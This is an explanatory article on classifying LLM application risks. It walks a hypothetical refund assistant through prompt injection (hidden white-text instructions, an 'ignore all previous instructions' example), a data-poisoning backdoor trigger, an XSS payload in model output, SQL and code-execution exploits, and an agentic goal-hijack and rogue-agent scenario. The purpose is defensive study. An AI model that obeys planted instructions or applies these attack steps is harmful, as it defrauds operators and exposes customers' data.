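# Security and safety risks in LLM applications: how they are classified and which cause the most harm

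## What can go wrong in an LLM application?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what should follow. An LLM application is software that includes an LLM and connects it to users, data, tools or other programs. Chat assistants are the most familiar kind, but developers also build LLMs into email clients, coding tools, recruitment systems and help desks.

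A model on its own only produces text, but it can do more harm when an application connects it to other systems. Shifat, Baburaj and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM-Enabled Open-Source Systems in the Wild* that model output can trigger file operations, system commands, database queries and calls to outside services. Bad output may therefore cause a payment or delete a folder. Applications can also leak data, run up costs, or give wrong answers that somebody relies on.

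Security practitioners sort these risks into lists. The best known is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a community of security specialists. OWASP (2026) published the latest edition in August. Anyone who wants to act on such a list needs to know how the risks divide into types and which of them cause most of the observed harm.

### The parts of an application

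*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) describes four components: a user, the application, the model, and an external resource such as a web page. In its account, the application builds a prompt, sends it to the model, processes the response, and returns it to the user.

An imaginary retailer has a customer-service assistant that reads emails, searches company documents and can issue refunds. A customer writes that her kettle arrived broken.

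1. The application, which is ordinary code, receives the email.
2. It searches the company's documents and pulls out passages that look relevant, such as the returns policy. Developers call this step retrieval.
3. It assembles a prompt. First comes the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions ("You handle support for this shop. Refund only orders less than 30 days old."). The retrieved passages and the email follow.
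4. The model responds with a request to use a tool, meaning a function that the application will run on the model's behalf. This assistant has two: one looks up an order, the other issues a refund.
5. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the prompt and calls the model again, as many times as the case needs.
6. The final reply goes to the customer, and a summary of the case appears on a web page that the shop's staff read.

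Text that the developer did not write enters this process at three points, and model output leaves it at three others.

| Point | Direction | Who may have written the text, or what receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's email | In | Anyone with an email address |
| Retrieved documents | In | Staff and suppliers; customers too, if the company indexes old support threads |
| Tool results | In | The order database, including the delivery note that the customer typed at checkout |
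| Refund request | Out | The payment system |
| Reply | Out | The customer |
| Case summary | Out | Staff, and the browsers that display the page |

The delivery note is easy to miss because it comes from the company's own database and looks like internal data, but a stranger wrote it. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) likewise treats the system designer's prompt as trusted and retrieved documents, tool results and web pages as untrusted.

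### One channel for instructions and data

The model receives all text in one sequence, its context window, as tokens (words or fragments of words), even if the application tracks which text came from the developer and which came from a stranger.

Older software has had a version of this problem for decades. *StruQ* (2024) compares prompts with SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A database accepts a query as a single string that mixes control (the command to perform) with data (the name to look up). If a web form pastes a visitor's input straight into that string, the visitor can type a fragment of SQL and the database will run it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the value separately so that the database never interprets the value as a command.

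Prompt injection is text that reaches a model as input and makes it depart from what the developer intended. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model does not treat instructions and data separately. It only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. He thinks there is a good chance that developers will never fully eliminate prompt injection. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly concludes that the delimiters, role labels and written warnings now used in prompts are useful engineering but create no hard boundary between instructions and data.

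MITRE's *CWE-1427*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, illustrates the difficulty with a toy example. A small application asks a model to explain the difference between two catalogue entries whose IDs the user types in. An attacker types an ID followed by an order to ignore all previous instructions and write a pirate poem, and the model writes one. A few lines of code can fix this by rejecting any input that is not the letters "CWE", a hyphen and some digits.

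That works because legitimate input has a narrow form, whereas a legitimate complaint about a kettle can take any form. MITRE rates cleaning user input as highly effective against prompt injection, which seems right for catalogue numbers but far too optimistic for email. David C warns against filters that look for known bad phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase.

The attacker also doesn't need to be the person using the application. In early prompt injection, people mostly attacked their own chat sessions. But when an application retrieves outside content, an attacker can plant instructions on a page and wait for someone else's query to fetch them. Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2023) described this attack in *Not what you've signed up for* and called it indirect prompt injection. In the refund assistant, a malicious instruction in an indexed support thread could affect the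 next hundred customers who ask about the same product.

Developers can make this confusion less likely by marking which passages are data or by training models to give the developer's instructions priority. David C puts more weight on limiting what a confused model can do, and cites the rule that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The refund assistant breaks this rule because it can still operate the refund system while reading a stranger's email. A safer design would leave the refund decision to ordinary code, which could check that a return had arrived before paying.

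### Vulnerability, attack, incident and harm

The retailer lets the assistant refund up to $500 with no such check. A customer who plans to keep his $400 coffee machine emails to ask about his order. At the bottom of the email, in white text on a white background, he adds that the returns desk has received the machine and that the assistant must refund him in full. The model requests the refund, the application pays it, and the retailer loses $400.

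The missing check and the model's inability to identify the source of its instructions are together a vulnerability, a flaw that somebody could exploit, whether or not anybody has. The email is an attack, and the unauthorised refund is an incident, an event in which something went wrong. The lost $400 is the harm, the actual damage to a person, organisation or group.

Each step in this chain can occur without leading to the next. The vulnerability would have existed even if no one had ever sent such an email. The email would still have counted as an attack if the model had ignored the white text, because CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020), a glossary from the US cybersecurity agency, defines an attack as an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system. If a clerk had noticed the refund and cancelled it before the money moved, there would still have been an incident,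 but with little or no harm.

An incident does not need an attack either. Several definitions in *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST, cover weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident. Suppose an honest customer forwards a long email thread in which a different shop once wrote "we have refunded you in full", and the assistant pays out because of that sentence. The flaw and the loss are the same as before, but there is no attacker.

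"Incident" is the hardest of the four words to define. NIST's *Computer Security Incident* gathers several official definitions, some of which include occurrences that only potentially jeopardise a system. The OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, instead calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard" in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, includes near harm as well as harm, and Atherton and McGregor (2026) stress in *Editorial and Research Guide* that it records allegations without ruling on each factual claim. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

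Loose use of the word "incident" affects the evidence for the OWASP list. On its page for the 2026 edition, OWASP advertises research grounded in "thousands of real-world AI security incidents". Lambros and Wilson (2026), two of the project's leads, describe an analysis from that cycle in *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. They call all 6,639 of their labelled records incidents, but 6,297 come from vulnerability databases and 342 from a database of AI harms and controversies. About 95% of the records are therefore entries for disclosed flaws, which do not by themselves show that anyone exploited the flaws or lost anything because of them.

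### Security and safety

The white-text email is a security problem because it involves an attacker. Safety covers harm that can occur without one. For example, the assistant might tell a customer that she has 60 days to return the kettle when the policy allows 30. If she then misses the deadline, she loses money even though nobody attacked the system.

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) distinguishes safety from security by intent, using an example from computer networks. Noise on a line may corrupt a message by chance, and a checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal the damage. But an adversary can alter the message and recompute the checksum, so stopping them requires cryptography with a secret key. Defences against accidents can therefore fail completely against people who know how they work.

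In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) also distinguish the two fields by what each protects. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work protects the system from malicious outsiders. By this distinction, an attacker who extracts the assistant's confidential system prompt has caused a security failure even if no customer is harmed.

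Many cases are both security and safety failures. Suppose someone plants a line in a support thread that makes the assistant give customers a false telephone number for refunds, and the people who answer it collect card details. The injection is a breach of security, and the false answer harms customers who had no part in the attack. Lin and colleagues use injection that leads to harmful misinformation as an example of a security failure that causes a safety failure. A safety flaw can also become a security problem. If an assistant too readily believes claims of broken goods, customers who notice can exploit it by inventing breakages.

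Sources differ in how they use the terms "safety" and "security". Lin and colleagues observe that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use under "safety". Qi and colleagues also acknowledge borderline users, who feed a system hostile input out of curiosity or for fun.

The distinction matters when estimating how often failures will occur. Suppose one honest email in a million happens to contain wording that triggers a wrong refund. At 10,000 emails a day, that accident would happen about once every hundred days. An attacker who discovers the wording can trigger the refund every time. For this reason, Qi and colleagues consider past data a reasonable basis for estimating accidental failures but a much weaker one for estimating attacks. Few past records of a kind of attack are therefore weak evidence that it will stay rare.

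### CVE and CWE

Much of the data for counting security flaws comes from two catalogues. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of disclosed software vulnerabilities, each with its own record and identifier, according to the CVE Program's *About CVE*. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists types of weakness, which MITRE's *New to CWE* describes as general mistakes that can lead to vulnerabilities in particular products.

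A single flaw can carry both labels. CVE-2024-3303, a vulnerability in the software development platform GitLab, let an attacker use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue. GCVE's *CWE-1427* lists it under the same type of weakness as the pirate poem, which is building prompts so that the model fails to distinguish a user's input from the developer's directions. A neighbouring entry from MITRE, CWE-1426, covers products that fail to check a generative model's output.

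The labels don't fit LLM applications perfectly. Shifat and colleagues discuss a flaw in the language-processing library spacy-llm. The flaw is recorded under the general label for code injection, which correctly describes the defect in the code but omits how it is reached, through prompt templates and model-generated content. MITRE has a dedicated label for prompt injection, but advises that a different one may suit cases where the hostile text comes from a third-party source.

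### What "most" could mean

Which risk causes the most harm depends on how one measures harm. In a hypothetical year, the refund assistant misstates the returns policy to 3,000 customers, who each lose $4 in postage. A fraud ring uses white text to obtain 120 refunds of $500 each. The assistant also swears at a customer, whose screenshot leads to 40 news stories but no financial loss.

The swearing drew the most reports, the wrong answers made up the most events, and the fraud caused by far the most financial damage, at $60,000 against $12,000 for the next most costly problem. The number of events depends on how one chooses to count them. The fraud could be recorded as one incident or as 120, and the wrong answers as 3,000 incidents or as a single faulty sentence that the assistant repeated.

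Real collections differ in the same way. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) gives totals of over 750 distinct incidents and more than 3,000 reports about them. That averages about four reports per incident, and counting reports would give more weight to the incidents journalists found most interesting.

When people ask what causes the most harm, they usually mean damage, which is the hardest of the three measures to obtain. Damage has no common unit. OECD's *Name it to tame it* distinguishes physical, psychological and economic harm at different levels of severity, but there is no standard way to compare a leaked medical record with a $400 refund. Vulnerability catalogues such as CVE count the flaws that people have found and disclosed, not reports of harm, harmful events or damage.

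## How does the OWASP list divide the risks, and how has it changed?

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation that publishes free guidance on application security. Respan (2026), a company that sells tools for testing LLM applications, notes that OWASP's publications have no legal force. But auditors and corporate buyers treat them as a baseline, so a company that sells an LLM application may well be asked about the ten entries in a customer's security questionnaire.

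The foundation's GenAI Security Project maintains the LLM list. In its September announcement, OWASP (2026) said that hundreds of AI security experts contributed to the latest edition and that the project has over 30,000 members, counted on LinkedIn. Far fewer people seem to have voted on the ranking. Lambros and Wilson describe a survey in which about 29 practitioners scored the candidate risks. Some of the people and companies involved sell AI security, so they see these failures at work but also have a commercial interest in the subject. The project's new sponsors include WitnessAI and Evoke Security, and Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at the security company Exabeam.

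### Three editions

OWASP first released the list in 2023. The second edition is dated November 2024 but is called the 2025 list, and the third came out in August 2026. The ranks below follow Respan's comparison, which uses version 1.1 of the 2023 list.

| Entry | 2026 rank | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Earlier name, or what became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 | 6 | |
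| Excessive agency | 3 | 6 | 8 | |
| Supply chain | 4 | 3 | 5 | Supply chain vulnerabilities (2023) |
| Data and model poisoning | 5 | 4 | 3 | Training data poisoning (2023) |
| Unbounded consumption | 6 | 10 | 4 | Model denial of service (2023) |
| Misinformation | 7 | 9 | 9 | Overreliance (2023) |
| Hidden context exposure | 8 | 7 | – | System prompt leakage (2025) |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 9 | 8 | – | New in 2025 |
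| Improper output handling | 10 | 5 | 2 | Insecure output handling (2023) |
| Insecure plugin design | – | – | 7 | Split in 2025 between excessive agency and supply chain |
| Model theft | – | – | 10 | Merged in 2025 into unbounded consumption |

Most of the new names reflect a change in scope. OWASP replaced "overreliance," which described a user who trusts a model too much, with "misinformation," which describes the output itself, whether a person or a program acts on it. "Model denial of service" suggested an attacker who takes a system offline, and OWASP widened that category to include an attacker who leaves the system running and drives up the bill.

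OWASP removed the separate entries for plugins and model theft, but other entries now cover both risks. A plugin is an add-on that gives a model a tool. The excessive agency entry covers what the tool can do, and the supply chain entry covers where it came from. Model theft, in which someone copies a model by collecting huge numbers of its answers, is now listed as a possible result of uncontrolled use.

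Eight of the ten entries changed rank between 2025 and 2026. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the web security company Invicti, calls excessive agency's three-place rise the biggest on the list, but unbounded consumption rose four places. Insecure output handling has fallen furthest, from second in 2023 to tenth. Invicti thinks it fell because the risks above it became more urgent. *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* (2026), by HackerDNA, a company that runs hacking exercises, says it fell because web developers already know how to fix the problem. Neither explanation implies that the flaw has become less dangerous where it exists.

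Small differences in rank deserve little weight, particularly near the bottom of the list. OWASP set the 2026 order by counting the practitioners' vote for three quarters and incident records for one quarter. Lambros and Wilson could not separate the last four entries on that basis, so they report misinformation, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and insecure output handling as a group with no internal order, although the published list ranks them seventh to tenth.

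Comparing an entry's rank across editions is also risky, because its contents may have changed. The working group behind the 2026 list considered 20 candidates: the ten existing entries, six new ones that it held back, and four narrower risks that it folded into existing entries. According to Respan, the group put attacks hidden in images or sound under prompt injection, the swapping of one model file for another under supply chain, and fine-tuning that strips out a model's safety training under data and model poisoning. It put insecure code written by coding assistants under insecure output handling, which therefore grew in the same year that it fell to last place.

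The reference numbers also change meaning between editions. In a security report, "LLM06" refers to sensitive information disclosure if the report follows the 2023 list, excessive agency if it follows the 2025 list, and unbounded consumption if it follows the 2026 list. Lambros and Wilson use the 2025 numbers in their analysis of the 2026 edition, so they list misinformation as LLM09, although it is LLM07 in the edition OWASP published.

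### The ten entries in the refund assistant

Prompt injection has ranked first on all three lists. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP's definition covers input from legitimate users as well as malicious ones, so the honest customer's forwarded thread is an example, as is the white-text email. Injection can also come through non-text input. If the assistant accepts photographs, a customer could place a printed note beside her kettle telling the model to approve the refund, and a filter that checks only the email's wording would miss it. If the assistant keeps notes on customers between conversations, an injected instruction can end up in those notes and affect later cases.

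Sensitive information disclosure occurs when an application exposes confidential, regulated, privileged or proprietary data through an unauthorised channel. The refund assistant would do this if it quoted one customer's address from an old support thread to another customer. Respan's account of the 2026 entry also counts logs, the values that a model passes to its tools, and response times as channels. A contractor with access to the assistant's logs, for example, might find every customer's order details there. Models can also leak their training data. HackerDNA describes an attack from November 2023, cited by OWASP, in which prompts made of a repeated token caused OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo to output more than 10,000 memorised training examples, at a cost to the attackers of roughly $200.

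OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* gives three root causes: too much functionality, too many permissions and too much autonomy. The assistant would have too much functionality if its order-lookup tool could also change delivery addresses. It would have too many permissions if the tool logged in to the database with an account that could read every customer's orders, and too much autonomy if it paid large refunds without anyone's approval. The entry applies whatever caused the model's mistake, so it covers a refund paid because the model misread a date as well as one paid because of white text. OWASP wants the payment system, not the model, to decide whether a refund is allowed. It also suggests limiting the rate of actions, but only to reduce the damage, since a cap of ten refunds an hour still lets a fraudster take the first ten.

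The supply chain entry concerns parts that the developer got from others, including models, datasets and the software that runs them. Suppose the retailer downloads a free model that a stranger has adapted for customer service. Developers often share models in a Python file format called pickle, which can run code as soon as a program opens the file, so the retailer could expose its server to an attack just by loading the model. HackerDNA also reports a newer variant that OWASP calls slopsquatting. Coding assistants tend to invent plausible names for software packages, and attackers register those names in advance so that programmers who follow the assistant's recommendation install the attackers' package.

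Data and model poisoning means corrupting the material a model learns from or retrieves, so that the bad behaviour is already in place when a customer writes in. For example, the retailer might train its model on old support tickets, and someone with access to the archive could add a few hundred fake tickets in which any customer who mentions "the blue courier" gets an immediate refund. The model would pass ordinary tests, because no tester would think to mention a blue courier. Removing such a backdoor is harder than patching software, because the retailer would have to recheck its data and retrain the model, or replace it.

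OWASP's slides on the 2025 list define unbounded consumption as LLMs generating outputs from inputs, which describes all LLM use. Under the much clearer 2026 definition, an application has this flaw when it allows excessive, uncontrolled use of the model, so that attackers can disrupt the service, run up its costs or copy the model. For example, if an email asks the refund assistant to check a complaint against every order since 2019, one at a time, and this takes 300 model calls at five cents each, the email costs the retailer $15, and 2,000 such emails cost $30,000. Limiting the number of emails per hour offers weak protection because one email can cost a thousand times as much as another, so the retailer also needs a limit on spending.

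Misinformation is wrong or unsupported output that is believable enough to influence a decision or an automated action, such as when the assistant tells a customer she has 60 days to return a kettle but she has 30.

Hidden context is everything the application gives the model but does not intend the user to see, including the system prompt, retrieved policy text and tool descriptions. Exposing it can be trivial or disastrous, depending on what the developer put there. A refund assistant that reveals its 30-day rule only repeats what is on the returns page, but if it reveals that refunds up to $500 need no approval, a customer can use that limit to make fraudulent claims. The worst case is a password or access key in the prompt, which SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM* rates as critical. Developers can avoid most of this harm by assuming that users will eventually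 read the whole prompt.

Vector and embedding weaknesses arise in the retrieval step. Many applications find relevant passages by converting each one into an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that is similar for passages with similar meanings. They convert the customer's question in the same way and fetch the passages whose numbers are closest. Suppose the firm that hosts the refund assistant serves 50 shops and keeps all their documents in one index. A question about kettles may then fetch another shop's customer correspondence about kettles. The retrieved text contains no hostile instruction, so this isn't prompt injection. Ordinary access flaws can increase the risk. HackerDNA cites two of OWASP's examples, in the retrieval products Milvus and RAGFlow, which both scored 9.3 out of 10 on the standard severity scale.

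Insecure output handling, which OWASP has called improper output handling since 2025, means passing model output to another program or a display without checking it. For example, the staff's web page might run code that the model copied from a customer's email into its case summary.

### One email, several labels

These ten entries mix different types of things, and a single incident can involve several of them. Prompt injection and poisoning are methods of attack. Excessive agency and insecure output handling are design flaws, which can exist in an application without anyone attacking it. Sensitive information disclosure is a consequence, however the data got out. Supply chain describes where a problem came from. Unbounded consumption combines a flaw (no limit on use), an attack (expensive requests) and a consequence (the bill).

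OWASP calls nearly everything a vulnerability, which hides the difference between a flaw and its results. For example, its 2025 entry on misinformation opens by calling wrong output a "core vulnerability", but a wrong answer is usually the result of a flaw in the system.

One hostile email shows the overlap. A customer asks the refund assistant to repeat its instructions and learns that refunds up to $500 need no approval. A week later he sends the white-text email that falsely reports the return of his $400 coffee machine. This version also tells the assistant to look up another customer, Mrs Hall, and include her address in the reply. The assistant refunds the $400 and sends him her address.

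| Possible label | The case for it | The repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Text in the email overrode the developer's instructions | Keep strangers' text away from a model that can pay refunds |
| Excessive agency | The model could pay without approval and look up any customer | Require proof of return; limit lookups to the sender's own orders |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Mrs Hall's address reached a stranger | Block replies that contain another customer's details |
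| Hidden context exposure | The customer learned the $500 limit from the system prompt | Keep the limit in the payment system's code |
| Misinformation | The model accepted a false return as fact, and a payment followed | Compare the claim with warehouse records |
| Insecure output handling | The payment system acted on the model's request unchecked | Validate each request before acting on it |

The top three labels all fit the event well. Hidden context exposure describes the whole event less well, because the trick would also have worked if the customer had guessed the limit. According to Invicti, OWASP presents such exposure as amplifying other risks. The event technically meets the definition of misinformation, but the falsehood came from the customer, and few people would call a fraud misinformation.

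Insecure output handling is the hardest to judge. OWASP distinguishes it from excessive agency by saying that it concerns insufficient scrutiny of the model's output. The payment system applied no scrutiny, but the request had a real order number, the right amount, and a total under the limit, so a program that checked only the format would have let it through. Checking the warehouse records as well would have stopped it, but that check could count as either scrutiny of output or a limit on the model's authority. Excessive agency seems the better label because the shop's main mistake was to let a model spend money based on a stranger's unverified claim, though a careful analyst could choose insecure output handling.

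OWASP describes almost the same event in a 2025 example, where a personal assistant has access to a user's mailbox so that it can summarise incoming messages. A hostile email tricks the model into searching the inbox for sensitive information and forwarding it to the attacker. The attack starts with prompt injection and ends in disclosure, but OWASP uses it to illustrate excessive agency, because the assistant only needed to read mail and its tool could also send it. OWASP proposes a tool that can't send mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

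The label a developer gives an attack can lead them to fix only part of the problem. HackerDNA recommends a test from the 2026 edition, which the programmer Simon Willison devised and named the "lethal trifecta". An application is in danger when it can read private data, takes in untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. HackerDNA claims that removing any one of these prevents the serious attacks. The refund assistant has all three, and if it lost access to other customers' records, Mrs Hall's address would be safe. The fraudster would still get the $400 refund, because he needs only his own data to claim it. The test is designed for leaks, so a developer who treats the email only as a disclosure problem may overlook the refund.

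The overlap does little harm to someone using the list as a checklist, and it may even help, because a developer who works through all ten entries gets several chances to notice what is wrong with the refund assistant. Overlap becomes a problem when people count incidents. Suppose 100 shops suffer the same attack and each reports it once. An analyst who classifies the events by method of attack will record 100 prompt injections and no disclosures. Classifying them by the damage to customers reverses those totals, and allowing several labels per event produces at least 300 labels.

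Lambros and Wilson ran into this difficulty when they had language models each choose a single category for every record. The models had trouble separating hidden context exposure from prompt injection, because attackers often extract the hidden context to write a better injection, as the coffee-machine customer did. The models also confused vector weaknesses with data poisoning.

The overlap extends to the candidates that OWASP left off the published list. Lambros and Wilson give the example of a fake video that spreads political falsehoods. It fits misinformation because the content is false. It also fits "weaponized LLM abuse", one of the six candidates that OWASP held back, because somebody made it as a weapon. It fits "cross-modal safety bypass", which OWASP folded into prompt injection, because it uses video. They attribute this overlap to ambiguity in the categories themselves, which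 a better classifier could not remove.

### Components and actors

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with input from more than 100 specialists. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and chooses its own actions. According to Invicti, the LLM list covers models used as components inside an application, while the agentic list covers models that act as agents, which can use tools, keep memory between sessions, and affect other systems.

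The refund assistant is a component when it handles one email with two tools and then stops. The retailer could turn it into an actor by telling it to clear the whole backlog of returns overnight. It would then remember earlier cases, decide which returns to handle first, and exchange messages with an agent that manages stock and another that books couriers.

The names in the next table come from FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* and a summary by the security company Tenable (2025). The examples illustrate each risk using the overnight agent.

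| Agentic entry | How it might look at the retailer |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | A planted email changes the agent's task from settling returns to refunding every order over $300 |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent runs its bulk-refund tool on orders that nobody complained about |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | An attacker uses the agent's finance login to read payroll files |
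| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A courier-booking tool from an outside developer contains hostile instructions |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes a script to sort the backlog, and a customer's text runs as part of it |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A false note that a customer is "pre-approved" stays in the agent's memory for months |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | A forged message, apparently from the stock agent, confirms a return |
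| 8. Cascading failures | One false return record leads the stock agent to list a machine that isn't there, and the courier agent books its delivery |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | The agent's polished explanation persuades a clerk to approve a bad refund |
| 10. Rogue agents | A compromised agent goes on paying refunds that conflict with its original task |

Several of these risks are familiar. Goal hijack is largely what prompt injection does to an agent, and tool misuse is close to excessive agency. Forged messages between agents and cascading failures are newer, since they need at least two systems that act on each other's output. A cascade may start with a small mistake. One wrong entry about a coffee machine can lead to a lost sale, a wasted courier trip and a second angry customer, even though each agent along the way did its job correctly with the information it had.

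The two lists overlap. Akto's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* describes an AI system as falling under the agentic list if it has any one of several features, such as a goal, a memory or access to tools. Even the simple refund assistant qualifies, because it uses tools. Excessive agency also remains on the LLM list, although it only matters when a model can act. Invicti notes that OWASP added explicit references to the agentic list in the entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption, and Respan reports that OWASP advises people to read both lists. Two of the six candidates that the working group held back from the 2026 LLM list also seem closer to the agentic list. They cover poisoned long-term memory and the interfaces through which models reach their tools.

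The agentic list also exposes a weakness in one of OWASP's standard remedies for excessive agency, which is to have a person approve any high-impact action, such as a large refund. The clerk who approves refunds may see only the case summary that the model wrote. If white text has caused the model to write that the coffee machine was returned, she will probably approve the refund. Her approval protects the shop only if she can check the claim against a record the model did not write, such as the warehouse's log of what arrived.

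## How does unchecked model output become an attack?

A clerk's approval protects the shop even less if the approval page can run a stranger's code. Suppose the assistant can pay refunds of up to $500 by itself. For larger refunds, a clerk reads the model's case summary on a web page and clicks "approve". A customer wants a $900 refund for a coffee machine he plans to keep.

1. He emails a complaint and gives his order reference as `<script>approveRefund(88213)</script>`, which he asks the shop to quote exactly.
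2. The model writes an accurate summary of the complaint and copies the "reference" into it.
3. The application pastes the summary into the staff page.
4. The clerk opens the page. Her browser treats everything between the script tags as part of the shop's own software and runs it under her login. The refund goes through before she has read a word.

The mistake is in step 3, where the application passed on the model's text without checking it. This is called insecure output handling. The model itself did nothing very strange. An attack works only if an outsider can influence the model's text, the application trusts that text, and the program that receives it interprets part of it as a command.

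Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, argue that in attacks like this the model usually only carries the attacker's influence to a flaw it didn't create. The staff page would be just as vulnerable if the application pasted in the customer's email directly. Most web developers know not to do that with an email, but they may be less careful with a summary that their own system wrote.

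In the safe design, the page encodes the summary before displaying it. Encoding replaces each `<` with `&lt;`, which a browser shows as an angle bracket but doesn't treat as the start of a tag. The clerk then sees the code as text in the order reference, and it doesn't run. This works whatever the model wrote, so the shop doesn't have to recognise the attack. The retailer could also take the order number from its database instead of from the model, and set the page to block any script that appears in its text. If the payment system also checks the warehouse log, a script that does run still can't obtain a refund for a machine that was never returned.

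### Web pages, databases and terminals

The attack on the clerk is called cross-site scripting, or XSS. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a demonstration of it against the AI company DeepSeek's chat site. The prompt contained a script disguised in Base64, which encodes any data as plain letters and digits, and an instruction to decode it and return only the result. The chat page then ran the decoded script, which could read the user's login token. A filter that searched the prompt for web-page code would have missed the script, because it first appeared in readable form in the model's answer.

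In the DeepSeek case, the script ran in the same chat that contained the prompt, so an attacker would have to get a victim to submit the prompt. The refund assistant's version is worse because the application stores the summary, and the clerk only has to open it. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) cites a stored attack of this kind from the public catalogue, CVE-2026-27740, in which a web application trusted AI-generated content and displayed it without cleaning it.

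The right encoding depends on where the text will appear. Replacing angle brackets protects ordinary page text but does nothing about a link whose address is JavaScript. For this reason, the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises developers to encode output for its context, and lists HTML, Markdown and JavaScript as separate cases.

Databases are vulnerable in a similar way. Suppose the retailer's staff can ask the assistant how many kettles customers returned in May, and the model writes the SQL query to find out. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian recount earlier work by Pedro and colleagues on chatbots built this way. An outsider asked in plain English for everything in the users table, the model translated this into a valid query, and the application ran it. The chatbot's database login could run any statement on any table. Attackers could also use prompt injection to override instructions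 in the prompt not to delete or change records.

Parameterised queries, the standard defence against SQL injection, work well if ordinary code writes the query and the model only fills in an order number. They can't help if the model writes the entire query, because the attacker then influences the command itself. The retailer then has to rely on the permissions of the database login, which should allow it only to read records that the person asking is entitled to see. Fixed queries with blanks for the model to fill would be safer, but staff could then ask only the questions that a developer had thought of.

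Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list moved this entry to last place and extended it to terminals, the text windows in which programmers type commands, and to code editors that display the same kind of text. Terminals respond to ANSI escape sequences, short runs of control characters that change the colour of text or move the cursor. According to MITRE, an attacker can use these sequences to clear the screen or fake a prompt, and in some terminals to run code.

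An engineer at the retailer might read the assistant's log in a terminal. If the model has copied a customer's escape sequences into the log, those sequences could hide the line that records a $500 refund, although the line remains in the file. Encoding the output for web pages wouldn't prevent this, since escape sequences don't need angle brackets. The application should remove control characters or print them as visible symbols.

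### Programs that run the model's code

Language models can be unreliable at arithmetic, so developers often have the model write a short program and let a computer run it. *Generative AI Models* (2024) describes a web application that uses this method to solve math problems that users type in words. An attacker can word a "problem" so that the model writes code to encrypt a connected database or print its contents, and the application then runs that code. This is called remote code execution, which means the attacker can run programs of their choice on someone else's machine.

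LangChain, a widely used framework of ready-made parts for building LLM applications, had almost exactly this flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023) covers LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, in which the component for maths questions passed the model's output to `exec`, a Python function that runs any code it receives. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10 in its own *CVE-2023-29374* (2023).

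*Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) presents LLMSmith, a tool that searches a framework's source code for such flaws. It starts from functions that run code, such as `exec`, and traces backwards to find every route from a function that accepts outside text. LLMSmith found 51 routes in 11 frameworks. The researchers tested these by hand and confirmed 20 vulnerabilities, which received 13 CVE identifiers. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one let an attacker read and write files. In 17 of the 20, the attacker only needed to send a prompt. The other three began with a malicious file or a direct request to the software.

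The team next looked for public applications that might have inherited the flaws. They searched the code-sharing site GitHub for projects that used six of the vulnerable functions, and app directories for products with similar descriptions. They found 51 applications to attack.

A model asked to run code may invent a plausible result instead. LLMSmith therefore posed problems that a model can hardly solve by prediction, such as computing a random string's hash, a long fingerprint that changes completely if one letter of the string changes. If an application answered at least two of three such problems correctly, it was probably running real code. LLMSmith then tried to run harmless system commands, contact an outside server, and finally install a program that would give the attacker lasting control.

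The attacks succeeded on 17 of the 51 applications, 16 through code execution and one through SQL injection. The researchers could take control of the server on 14 of them and gain administrator privileges on four.

The team chose applications that seemed likely to have the flaw, so one third is not an estimate for LLM applications in general. It also understates the danger within that group, because 13 of the applications were malfunctioning and ten couldn't run code at all. The attacks worked on 17 of the remaining 28. Access to source code made a large difference. The team broke into 14 of the 24 applications whose code they could read, but only three of the other 27. Many of these products were early experiments, and the results are for software from 2023 and early 2024.

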